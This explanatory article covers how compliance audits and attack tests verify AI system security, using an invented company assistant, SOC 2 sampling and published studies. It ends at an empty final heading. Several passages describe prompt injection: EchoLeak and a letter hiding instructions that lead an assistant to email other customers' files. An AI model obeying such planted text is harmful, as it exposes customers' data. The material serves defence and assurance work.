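# Verifying the security of AI systems with compliance audits and attack tests

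## What "secure" means for an AI system, and two ways to check it

AI security is the branch of computer security that protects AI systems from people who want to steal from them, misuse them or stop them working. Like the rest of the field, it covers confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (only authorised people can change the data or what the system does) and availability (the system keeps running for those who rely on it).

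The two main ways to verify the security of a system, whether one's own or a supplier's, are compliance audits and attack tests. In a compliance audit, an examiner uses documents, interviews, samples and settings to check whether an organisation's safeguards meet a stated set of criteria. In an attack test, people try to defeat those safeguards with the owner's permission. Both methods are older than today's AI systems and also apply to them, but they produce different kinds of evidence, so a clean audit report does not prove that attacks would fail.

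### The parts of a deployed AI system

A system such as an office assistant has a language model at its centre, a program that takes in text and produces text, with a good deal of ordinary software around it. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 papers on the security of AI agents, which are systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of steps. They treat an agent as a hybrid in which the model draws on a memory, reads files and websites through retrieval tools, and changes things through execution tools, for instance by sending an email or running a command.

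Each addition gives an attacker another way in. A bare language model exposes a prompt, its weights and an output, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), whereas an agent also exposes tools, a memory, a file system and logins to other systems. The same work argues that the openings multiply rather than add up, which makes sense if text that enters through one part can do its damage through another. Verification therefore starts with a list. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and of the connections between them. For a typical deployed system it would look something like this:

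| Part | What it is | What an attacker may want |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that turns input text into answers and actions | To make it obey the attacker, or to draw out private data it learned in training |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make up the model | A copy, which lets whoever holds it run the model |
| Instructions | The system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's task and rules | To read the rules, or to change them and so alter every later answer |
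| Connected data | Files, databases and stored memory | To read private records, or to plant text that the model will read later |
| Tools | Functions for searching, sending email, editing records or running code | To send data out or make changes in the owner's name |
| Accounts | Logins of people, and the keys with which the system reaches other systems | Credentials that also work elsewhere |
| Hosting | Servers, networks, cloud services and logs | To run programs, run up costs, halt the service or erase traces |
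| Staff | The people who use, build and administer the system | A password, or approval for a change |

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the trustworthiness of logs among the things at stake, because an intruder may try to alter them to hide the attack and a later investigator has little other evidence.

An AI system differs from older software mostly in how the rows interact. A model takes in its instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as text, and it can mistake content for commands. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions, either typing it in directly or hiding it in material the model will read. Kim and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email passed through an assistant's retrieval system. It led the assistant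 to send sensitive data to a server the attacker controlled, without any user having to click on anything. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out that planted text can also take effect much later if an assistant keeps a memory between sessions.

### Controls, audits, certificates and opinions

A control is a safeguard that an organisation commits to operate, such as encrypting stored data or reviewing access rights each quarter. Under *security control*, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that the safeguard has to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability and meet a set of defined requirements. Some controls are specific to AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving an agent short-lived credentials that work for a single task, so that an attacker who takes over the agent through prompt injection has little time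 and few permissions to exploit.

Auditors separately assess whether a control would meet its aim if it worked as described (its design) and whether it did work that way over a period (its operating effectiveness). For example, a rule that managers review access rights every quarter may be well designed but still fail in operation because nobody did the summer review. An auditor who finds the missed review records a deviation.

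In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) name three assessment methods: examination (reading and inspecting), interviewing, and testing (running a system to compare what it does with what it should do). A compliance audit relies mainly on examination and interviews, though an auditor may also test a setting. The vocabulary for AI companies is newer and less settled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for organisations that assess AI systems, reserve "verification" in *Frontier AI Auditing* for confirming whether a specific claim is true and use "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system's properties. Their proposal covers developers of the most capable models and leaves out companies that only deploy them. It still affects deployers, because they consider an audit of a company that builds on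 someone else's model fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too.

An audit can end in a certificate or in an opinion. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another body, and it is worth asking which one.

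A SOC 2 report, by contrast, is an attestation, in which a licensed accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria published by the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, and signs an opinion on them. An interviewee in the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that SOC 2 is not a certification. The magazine belongs to the profession that sells these reports. In a report that OneTrust, a seller of compliance software, published on one of its own products, the auditor examined the design and operating effectiveness of controls from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. Those controls were meant to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company achieved its own service commitments and system requirements. Reasonable assurance is less than certainty, the report covers only that period, and the company set part of the standard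 it was judged against.

### Scans, penetration tests and two kinds of AI red teaming

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit that publishes a widely used list of security controls, notes that people often confuse vulnerability testing with penetration testing. A vulnerability scan is the cheaper of the two. A program compares the software on each machine with a database of known weaknesses and reports the matches. Scarfone and colleagues call it a fast and fairly easy way to measure surface weaknesses, but warn that scanners raise many false alarms and consider each weakness in isolation. Scanners therefore miss cases where several weaknesses that look minor can add up to a serious one.

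In a penetration test, testers look for weaknesses in a defined system and exploit them to see how far an attacker could get and what data or business processes would be harmed. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness.

A red-team test starts from an adversary's goal instead of a defined system. NIST's glossary entry *red team exercise* describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. Often only senior management knows about the exercise, so it also shows whether the defenders notice. Scarfone and colleagues say that such covert tests do not check every control or find every vulnerability, since their purpose is to show what damage an adversary could do. Once a team reaches its goal through one vulnerability, it has no reason to look for others.

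"AI red teaming" has two meanings on top of this. Many AI developers and researchers use it for attacks on a model's behaviour: testers write inputs meant to draw out forbidden or harmful answers. Security teams use it for attacks on the organisation and infrastructure around the model, with the model as one target among several. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, show how far apart the two communities have grown. They drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional ones. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component and none of the conventional papers did, while the AI papers left out scanning, vulnerability analysis and the exploitation of ordinary software. (These are counts of publications. Commercial teams may well mix the methods more than the literature suggests.)

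*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) likewise finds that current practice focuses too narrowly on the model. Majumdar works for Vijil, a company that sells testing of AI agents. The paper proposes system-level red teaming, which it defines more broadly than a security test. The process runs from the first idea to the system's retirement and includes asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

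Some specialists would rather keep the two practices separate. They argue that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that old security routines would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues concede many of the differences, including that many well-known AI weaknesses have no known fix, but reply that attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it is specific to AI. They add that sound components can combine into an insecure system, and that the right controls can make a system secure even when some of its components are not. Their position seems stronger for someone verifying a deployed system, because the test covers the whole system. It also means that "we red-teamed our AI" establishes very little until the supplier says what the testers attacked.

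### An invented assistant and its threat model

In this invented example, a company rents a language model from an outside developer and builds an assistant for its staff. When an employee asks about a customer, the assistant searches the customer files and answers. It can also send an email if asked. The developer keeps the model's weights. The company writes the system prompt, hosts the surrounding software with a cloud provider, and gives the assistant an account that can read all customer files and send email inside and outside the company. In ETSI's terms, the company is a system operator, and arguably also a developer because it built the system around the model.

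The company needs a threat model before anyone can judge whether this assistant is secure. A threat model is a statement of what the company is protecting, from whom, and what that attacker can do. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the attacker by goals, background knowledge and capabilities, and the same three categories apply here.

- **What the company protects:** the contents of the customer files, and control over the email that the assistant sends.
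- **Goal:** the attacker wants to get another customer's file out of the company.
- **Knowledge:** the attacker knows that the assistant exists and roughly what it can do, but has not seen the system prompt.
- **Capabilities:** the attacker is an outsider who works alone for up to four weeks with publicly available tools. They can become a customer and send in letters, which the company stores in their file. They can also email or phone the staff and probe any system that faces the internet. They start without a staff login and cannot edit the assistant's code.
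- **Out of scope:** employees who turn against the company, theft of the weights from the developer, and attempts to overload the service.

The threat model's exclusions matter as much as the threats it covers. This one excludes dishonest administrators, so an administrator might empty the customer files even if everything verified under the model was correct.

### Three claims inside "the system is secure"

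When a supplier says that its system is secure, it may be making any of three claims. A control claim states that a control exists and operated. An attack claim states that a named attack fails. A resistance claim states that an attacker of stated ability cannot reach a stated goal. The company with the invented assistant could make one of each:

| Kind of claim | The company's claim | Evidence it needs |
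|---|---|---|
| Control claim | "From October 2025 to September 2026 we reviewed every quarter which people and programs could read the customer files, and removed access that nobody could justify." | Records of all four reviews, the access lists behind them, and samples of the removals |
| Attack claim | "Instructions hidden in one customer's file do not make the assistant email another customer's data to an outside address." | A counted series of attempts on a stated version of the assistant, with success defined beforehand |
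| Resistance claim | "An outsider working alone for four weeks with public tools cannot get another customer's file out of the company." | Attack tests in which people of that ability choose their own route, plus reasons to think that the routes they did not try are closed |

The control claim can be true while the attack claim is false. A reviewer who checks the assistant's account will find that it can read files and send email, and will approve both permissions because the assistant needs them for its work. The hidden instruction uses the same permissions. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) bases its threat model on this situation, in which the agent is well-meaning but fallible, the infrastructure works as designed, and the danger comes from authority beyond what the task requires. According to the paper, some of that authority is hard to remove without breaking the agent's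 function. In the invented case, the company could at least ask whether the assistant has to send email to outside addresses. ETSI's standard would require the company to ask, because it allows an AI system only the permissions that its function requires.

The attack claim, if true, doesn't establish the resistance claim either. Suppose the assistant ignores every hidden instruction that the testers plant. An attacker could still phone the help desk, pose as an employee and ask for a new password, a trick that Scarfone and colleagues list among ordinary penetration-testing methods. The resistance claim covers every route within the attacker's means, including routes nobody has thought of, and a failed attempt on one route is weak evidence about the rest. This makes it the hardest of the three claims to support, and it is the one customers usually care about. No test could support a resistance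 claim that doesn't specify limits. The federal control on penetration testing, as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, refers to the degree of resistance within specified constraints, such as time, resources and skills.

Attacks can also fail even though the control claim is false. Suppose the company skipped two of its four reviews, and an employee who left in March could still open the customer files in August. Outside testers might not find that account in four weeks. Scarfone and colleagues say testers are less likely than examiners to find weaknesses in policy and configuration, because testers have limited time and avoid methods that could disrupt the system. An auditor who compares the access list with a list of former employees could find the account in an hour.

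## Auditing the controls on encryption, logging and access

Before an auditor compares an access list with a list of former employees, the company and the auditor agree which system to examine and which criteria to use. Afterwards, the auditor decides how much any forgotten account matters. Suppose a customer of the company with the hypothetical assistant asks for a SOC 2 report. The company hires an accounting firm to examine the year from October 2025 to September 2026.

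### Scope, criteria and the system description

The company chooses which system, period and categories the auditor covers. The five categories are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every SOC 2 report includes security, and the others are optional. Under the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), which are now in force, an examination may cover an entire organisation or only a subsidiary or division. A report with the company's name on the cover may therefore describe only a small part of the company. If the company launched the assistant in May and limited the scope to its customer database and website, the auditor might never look at the assistant.

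The criteria set goals and let each company choose how to meet them. Under one of the access criteria, for example, a company should grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, and give no more access than each role needs. The criterion doesn't specify how often to review access or which software to use. Zeltser explains in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that SAS 70, an older type of report, had no set criteria, so the company picked the controls and the auditor looked only at those. SOC 2 sets the topics, but the company still decides which systems the report covers and how its controls meet each criterion.

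Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a suitable control often has. Baker Tilly, which sells these audits, gives documented data flow diagrams as an example in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. A company can meet a criterion without addressing every point of focus, so the points are more like prompts for the auditor than requirements.

The company then describes its system, and the auditor judges the description and the controls against separate criteria. According to a statement on health-plan cybersecurity published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the AICPA's 2018 description criteria apply to the description, and the 2017 criteria apply to the design and operating effectiveness of the controls. An accurate description of the assistant would trace a customer's letter into the file store, through the search function to the outside developer's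 model, and into an answer or an email. An auditor with only a list of servers could easily miss much of that route.

A customer's file passes through the systems of two other companies, the model's developer and the cloud provider. A SOC 2 report can include a supplier's controls, or it can leave them out and list what the company assumes the supplier does. If the report leaves out the developer's controls, the auditor's opinion doesn't cover what happens to the file on the developer's servers.

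### Testing design, then operation

The auditor first assesses the design of each control, and usually traces one real case from start to finish to confirm that the control exists in practice. The company's quarterly access review could fail at this stage if the review form listed only people's accounts, because the company could then hold all four reviews on time and never look at the assistant's account.

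To test how a control operates, the auditor needs evidence from the whole audit period. NIST's SP 800-53A (2022), a manual for assessing the controls used by US federal agencies, includes the three methods that Scarfone and colleagues described and calls them "examine", "interview" and "test". The manual breaks each control into small statements, which the assessor marks "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". For account management, an assessor might examine the lists of active and recently disabled accounts, interview the administrators, and test the mechanism that disables an account. The assessor also chooses one of three levels of depth and one of three levels of coverage, so assessing a control can mean an afternoon's reading or several weeks of work.

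SOC 2 auditors work in much the same way. They may also repeat a control themselves, for instance by redoing an access review from the original lists to see whether they get the same result. Under their professional standards, they can't rely on an employee's word alone to conclude that a control operated.

The boundary with attack tests isn't absolute. SP 800-53A counts penetration testing of key components among the things an assessor may do under "test", and has an appendix on the subject. Even a modest check can resemble an attack. An auditor could sign in as a junior employee, ask the assistant for a file that this employee has no right to open, and see whether it refuses. This is still a control test, because the auditor compares one safeguard with its specification. A penetration tester would also look for routes that nobody wrote a control for. (SOC 2 auditors sometimes use the results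 of penetration tests as evidence too.)

### What a clean sample can show

Some controls operate thousands of times a year, so the auditor checks a sample. Suppose the company granted access to its systems 600 times in the year, and a manager was supposed to approve each grant. The auditor picks 25 grants at random and finds an approval for every one.

Let *p* be the true deviation rate, meaning the share of all grants that had no approval. A randomly chosen grant is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* grants in a sample are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

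(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 25, 0.05^(1/25) is about 0.887, so the bound is about 11%. If the true rate were higher, a clean sample of 25 would occur less than one time in twenty.

| Items checked, no deviations | 95% upper bound on the deviation rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For samples of 25 or more, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. One deviation among the 25 would raise the bound to about 18%.

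So the clean sample is compatible with more than 60 unapproved grants among the 600. The true number may well be zero, and the auditor will have other reasons to think it is low, but the sample alone can't show that. The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose at random from a complete list. It doesn't apply if the company picked the 25 grants. If an administrator gave some people access without opening a ticket, and the auditor sampled from the tickets, those grants had no chance of being chosen. Auditors therefore check where a list came from before they sample from it.

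When a control runs only a few times a year, the auditor might as well check every instance. The access review happens four times a year, and an auditor who checked two at random would have an even chance of overlooking a single missed review. Software with a fixed setting does the same thing each time, so one check of an automated control's setting can be enough, provided the auditor also finds out who could have changed it during the year.

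The bound is on how often the company failed to follow its own procedure, averaged over the year, so none of these percentages is the chance of a break-in. An attacker also doesn't choose targets at random. Suppose a daily check for open accounts lapsed for two weeks. A random sample of 25 days would miss the lapse more than a third of the time, and an outsider with four weeks to attack could use an account that stayed open because of it. On the other hand, a company could have a high deviation rate because managers signed approvals a day late, which would help an attacker very little. An attack that uses a properly approved permission can succeed every time even if the deviation rate is zero.

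### Deviations, opinions and the two types of SOC 2 report

When the auditor finds a deviation, they investigate its cause and extent. For example, if one of 25 employees who left kept a working login for five months, the auditor would check whether anyone used it, whether another control (such as the quarterly review) should have caught it, and whether the same cause affected other accounts. If other controls compensated for the failure, the auditor can list the deviation in the results and still conclude that the company met the criterion.

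The auditor's opinion can take four forms. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the description fair and the controls suitable in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular failing. An adverse opinion means the failings are both serious and widespread, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion. A report with an unqualified opinion can still list deviations, such as a forgotten login, which a reader who stops at the opinion may miss.

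The type of report determines how much of this work the auditor did. A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives an opinion on the description and design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. A company could get a Type 1 report dated the day after it switched on logging. That is a reasonable first step for a new system, but only a Type 2 report has evidence to support a claim that the company reviewed access every quarter.

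### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

Many suppliers offer an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate instead of a SOC 2 report, or alongside it. The standard sets requirements for an information security management system, the way an organisation finds its security risks, decides what to do about them, and checks that it did so. An annex to the current edition, from 2022, lists 93 controls, including ones for cryptography, logging and access rights. The organisation compares the controls it needs with this list and records in a "statement of applicability" which ones it includes or leaves out, and why.

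The certification body normally audits in two stages. It first checks the documents and the organisation's readiness, and then looks for evidence that the system works in practice. The organisation must correct any serious failure to meet a requirement, called a "major nonconformity", before it can receive the certificate. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

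The certificate alone gives much less information about individual controls than a Type 2 report, because it lists a scope but no tests or results. The standard also lets an organisation accept a risk, so the company could record that hidden instructions might mislead its assistant, have the responsible manager approve the remaining risk, and still comply. The statement of applicability and any entries about the assistant in the risk records are therefore worth requesting.

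ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to the management of AI. Its annex lists 38 controls, which cover matters such as an AI system's data, life cycle, suppliers and event logs. The standard also requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, so security is only one of several concerns. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that sells audits against this and other standards, describes it as a framework for organisation-level governance. A certificate could therefore be good evidence that someone at the company is responsible for the assistant and reviews its risks, but weak evidence that the assistant would ignore a malicious letter.

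### Encryption: stored files and readable copies

To audit encryption, the auditor works from a list of the places where the company keeps customer data, including backups, and checks the encryption setting on each. The keys need as much attention, so the auditor also checks who can use them, how the company replaces them and whether it records their use. For data sent between systems, the auditor can try to connect with no encryption or outdated encryption and see whether the receiving system accepts the connection.

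An AI assistant adds to the places where customer data is stored. Its search index may contain passages copied from customer files, and its memory and logs may hold more copies. An auditor who works from last year's list of databases could confirm that every database on it is encrypted and still miss these newer copies.

If the list is complete and the control passes, someone who steals a disk or finds a stray backup can't read it without the key. This matters because the outsider in the company's threat model may probe any internet-facing system and might find a badly protected backup.

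The assistant, however, has to read the files to answer questions about them. When its account requests a file, the storage system decrypts the file, as it would for any authorised program. An attacker who plants an instruction in a letter doesn't have to decrypt anything, because the assistant fetches the readable text and can put it in an email. Encrypting the email's connection wouldn't prevent the theft, since it would only stop others from reading the file on its way to the attacker. The readable text also goes to the outside developer, whose model has to process it. The audit of the company's storage settings doesn't establish how long the developer keeps that text or who can see it there.

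### Logging: what the company records and who responds

A log is a record of events, such as logins, file reads and changes to settings. The auditor checks which events the company records, how long it keeps the logs and who could delete them. A simple test is to perform an action and look for it in the log. If the company has a control for responding to alerts, the auditor samples alerts and traces each one to the person who dealt with it.

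The choice of which events to log matters a great deal for the assistant. An ordinary log might show that its account opened a customer file at 10:14 and sent an email at 10:15, which are both part of its job. To recognise an attack, an investigator would also need to know which employee had asked the question, what text the model had read and where the email went. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, addressed this problem in November 2026 in a framework for its examiners. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework includes keeping records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. It sets no new requirements for banks, but an auditor in any industry could apply the idea by picking one email that the assistant sent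 and asking the company to explain, from the logs alone, why the assistant sent it.

The meaning of a passed audit depends on how the control is worded. "We log all access to customer files" is true if the records exist, even if nobody has ever opened them. "A security analyst investigates each alert within one working day" is a stronger commitment, and the auditor can check it by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the response. SOC 2's criteria cover detecting, evaluating and responding to security events, so an auditor should look for more than stored records. But the company writes the control, and it may have committed only to checking a dashboard once a week.

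Even the stronger version leaves gaps. If no rule flags emails to unfamiliar addresses, the attack produces no alert for the analyst to review. An analyst may also close an alert on time but misjudge it. The auditor's sample shows that people followed the procedure for the alerts they received, but not that they would notice this attack. The log can also become a target, because a record detailed enough to reconstruct the assistant's actions probably contains passages from customer files.

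### Access: the assistant's account and the person asking

Reviewing documents is most useful for auditing access. The auditor takes the list of accounts and permissions directly from the system and compares it with approvals, job roles and departure dates. The auditor then checks the records of the quarterly reviews, including whether the company made the removals the reviewers requested. The auditor should check accounts used by programs in the same way. Each should have a named owner, an approved purpose and a credential that the company replaces periodically.

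When this control passes, the auditor has good evidence, within the limits of the sample, that the permissions on the list match those managers approved. The check finds old accounts and unexplained administrator rights, which attackers often exploit, more reliably than a few weeks of outside probing would.

The assistant's account passes too, since a manager approved its permission to read all customer files. Suppose the company has 5,000 customers and one employee is responsible for 40 of them. The file store shows 40 files if the employee opens it directly. But if the employee asks the assistant, the file store receives a request from the assistant's account, which is allowed to read all 5,000. Computer scientists call a program a "confused deputy" when it has broad authority and someone with less authority gets it to act for them.

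The outsider in the threat model can exploit the same gap without a login by hiding an instruction in a letter. When the employee asks about the customer who sent it, the assistant reads the letter and may follow the instruction and fetch any of the other files.

A better design would pass the employee's identity with each request, so that the file store applies the employee's own permissions. The hidden instruction could then reach at most the 40 files that this employee may read. That is a large reduction, but the other 39 customers' files could still be exposed. An auditor can test this control fairly easily by signing in as the employee and requesting a file outside those 40.

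The auditor of the original design has to judge whether to object. The account has the approval that the company's control requires, so there is no deviation. But under the criterion, access should match people's roles, and an auditor who understands how the assistant works could reasonably conclude that the control's design doesn't achieve this. An auditor who sees the account as just one more program account on a long list probably wouldn't object.

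### Criteria written for AI

Whether auditors raise such questions depends partly on the criteria. As of early December 2026, the AICPA has proposed AI-specific material for SOC 2 but has not put any into force. The current criteria date from 2017. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that the revision might require companies to change their controls and disclosures. EY, like Baker Tilly, sells audits. A company can include its AI assistant in the scope of an audit, and auditors can apply the general criteria on access or monitoring to it, but the criteria offer little guidance on attacks that work through a model's instructions.

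The AICPA announced a draft replacement for the SOC 2 criteria on 28 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the new points of focus include prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from or uses), model monitoring and training data management. The AICPA will take comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. Most SOC 2 reports that customers receive in 2027 will therefore probably still use the old criteria.

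The AICPA is also revising the criteria for the system description, as CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reported in November. Auditors are already preparing for the changes. KPMG, another firm that sells these examinations, has offered a webcast on when AI is relevant to a SOC examination and how it may affect the risk assessment, the description and the controls.

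Separately from SOC 2, the AICPA is working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on a certification for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk from such systems. The certification is in a pilot phase, and its full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

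AIUC's own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, combines the two kinds of check. According to Sensiba, an independent auditor reviews an agent's production code, settings and logs, and AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts before it receives a certificate. This addresses the customer's concern much more directly than a review of the organisation's policies would. However, Sensiba earns money from these assessments, and AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the attacks itself, so a buyer should ask for the results as well as the certificate.

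The proposed points of focus for SOC 2 are more modest. For the point on prompt manipulation, an auditor would presumably ask the company which control deals with hidden instructions. The company might answer that a filter scans every incoming letter. The auditor could then check the filter's design, choose 25 letters at random and find that the filter had scanned all of them. The auditor could then be 95% confident that less than about 11% of letters go unscanned, but would not know how many malicious letters the filter lets through, because measuring that requires sending it malicious letters.

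## Judging how far to trust an audit report

In December 2026, the customer who asked the company for a SOC 2 report receives one with an unqualified opinion. The customer still has to find out whether the report covers the assistant that will read the customer's files, and how thorough the audit was.

### Reading the report

A SOC 2 Type 2 report usually contains the auditor's opinion, a signed statement by the company's managers, a description of the system, and a table of controls, tests and results. The description is the best place to start because it defines what the rest of the report covers. The customer can trace one of its own letters through the company and check that the description lists every program that reads the letter, including the assistant.

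The customer can ask for a separate report on each supplier that the description lists as left out of the audit, probably the cloud provider and the model's developer. The report also lists what the company expects its customers to do, such as reporting when someone with a login leaves. The auditor assumed that customers do these things, so a customer who doesn't has less protection than the opinion suggests.

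The audit period ended on 30 September, and the auditor's tests don't cover anything later. Some companies fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed, but no auditor has checked it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that rely on these reports, suggests asking about new infrastructure, security staff and suppliers. For an AI system, new models and tools are also worth asking about. If the company first let the assistant send email in October, the auditor examined a less dangerous system than the one the customer would use.

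The customer should read each deviation in the table of tests and judge it by what an attacker could have done with it. A login left open for a former employee matters more than five late signatures. If the table has no deviations, the company may be careful or the auditor may have done very little, and the wording of the tests can help to tell which. "Inquired of the administrator" means only that the auditor asked someone, and "inspected the access policy" means only that a policy exists. "Inspected approvals for 25 of 600 access grants" is much better, because the reader can work out how much the sample shows. The auditor may also report that a control couldn't be tested because the relevant event never occurred during the period. That is plausible for a disaster recovery plan, but the customer should count how many controls went untested for this reason.

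The company under audit normally chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to please it. Financial auditors have the same incentive, and the profession relies on licensing, standards and reviews by other firms to counter it. The customer can check the audit firm's licence and ask for its latest peer review. Many companies also use software called a compliance platform to collect evidence for the audit, and the seller may recommend the auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to ask the seller what the auditor can access and when, and to confirm that the auditor designed the tests. According to RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a growing number of audit firms own shares in such platforms. RISCPoint sells compliance services, and its press release doesn't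 name any of the firms.

A patient reader can find all of these limits by reading the report or asking questions. But the report may not reveal a gap in the standard, a violation the assessor missed, or work the auditor didn't do.

### Gaps in the standard

In *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues looked for security problems that would remain in an organisation that followed a standard perfectly. They read three US standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, the payment card industry's data security standard (PCI DSS), and one of the standards for the electric grid. At least three researchers read each one, and they discarded any problem they couldn't agree on. They took the text literally, as a checklist. All four experts they later consulted had seen auditors use the standards this way.

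The researchers found 148 problems, 81 of them in the tax rules, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. They rated 28 as high or extremely high risk. For example, the tax rules let technicians restore a system from a backup without first checking whether an attacker had tampered with it. The card standard required companies to fix the weaknesses that a penetration test found, but set no deadline. It also told assessors to run extra checks on two safeguards only if the company had them, so a company could avoid those checks by not installing the safeguards.

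One problem that the researchers rated as low risk would matter more in a company with an AI assistant. The tax rules limited people to the information they needed, but set no similar limit for programs. An assistant with permission to read every file could comply with a rule like that.

The four experts assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The confirmed share can't be generalised to all 148 problems, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts most of the serious ones. The results also varied considerably between standards. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, confirmed only one of nine problems and called seven plausible, partly because other grid standards fill some of the gaps. Two of the three rejections came from New York City's security staff, who said that standard practice already went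 beyond the tax rules. Those two rejections support the researchers' argument more than they weaken it, because a less careful organisation could pass the same audit without the extra protection.

Stevens and colleagues studied versions from 2014 and 2016, and the card industry's council has since fixed at least one of the problems they reported. They didn't study SOC 2, where a gap is more likely to lie in the controls the company chose. To look for such a gap, the customer can pick the attack it fears most, such as a hidden instruction in a letter, and search the table for a control that would stop that attack.

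### Violations that the assessor misses

Sometimes the standard has the right rule but the assessor fails to enforce it. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested this in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. Online shops that take card payments must pass a remote scan every quarter by a company that the card industry's council has approved. The researchers built a working shop with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the shop had to fix 26 of those 29 to comply.

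They then ordered scans from six services, two of which sold card-industry scans without the council's approval. After each scan they fixed only what the service demanded, then scanned again until the service certified the shop.

| Scanning service | Price | Approved | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left at certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
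| Scanners 1 and 4 (same technology) | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide, since the $250 service left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one. Some flaws remained because the scanners missed them. For example, none of the services reported that the shop sent sensitive information, such as login details, over an unencrypted connection. Other flaws were detected, but the services passed the shop anyway. Every service detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the industry's guidelines, but only two made the researchers fix it.

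The services do seem to have made an effort, since one scan sent 147,038 requests to the shop. The researchers also ran four general website scanners on flaws that the card-industry scanners had missed, and these found very little more. Flaws in a website's own code are hard to detect from outside, so more effort alone probably wouldn't have found most of them.

Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 live shops with their own, less intrusive tool, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This figure is weaker evidence than the experiment. The researchers didn't see the shops' certificates, but assumed that most had passed a scan because banks require it. The most common disqualifying flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a missing check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which helps an attacker only if they can also tamper with such a script. More directly dangerous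 flaws were rarer. About 14% of the shops let sensitive information travel unencrypted, and 5% exposed a database port to the internet.

The study didn't cover on-site audits, and a SOC 2 auditor can see settings and records that a remote scanner can't. But the auditor has a commercial incentive similar to that of the scanning services. Shops pick their scanning service, and one that fails more shops may lose customers to one that fails fewer.

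### Work that may not have been done

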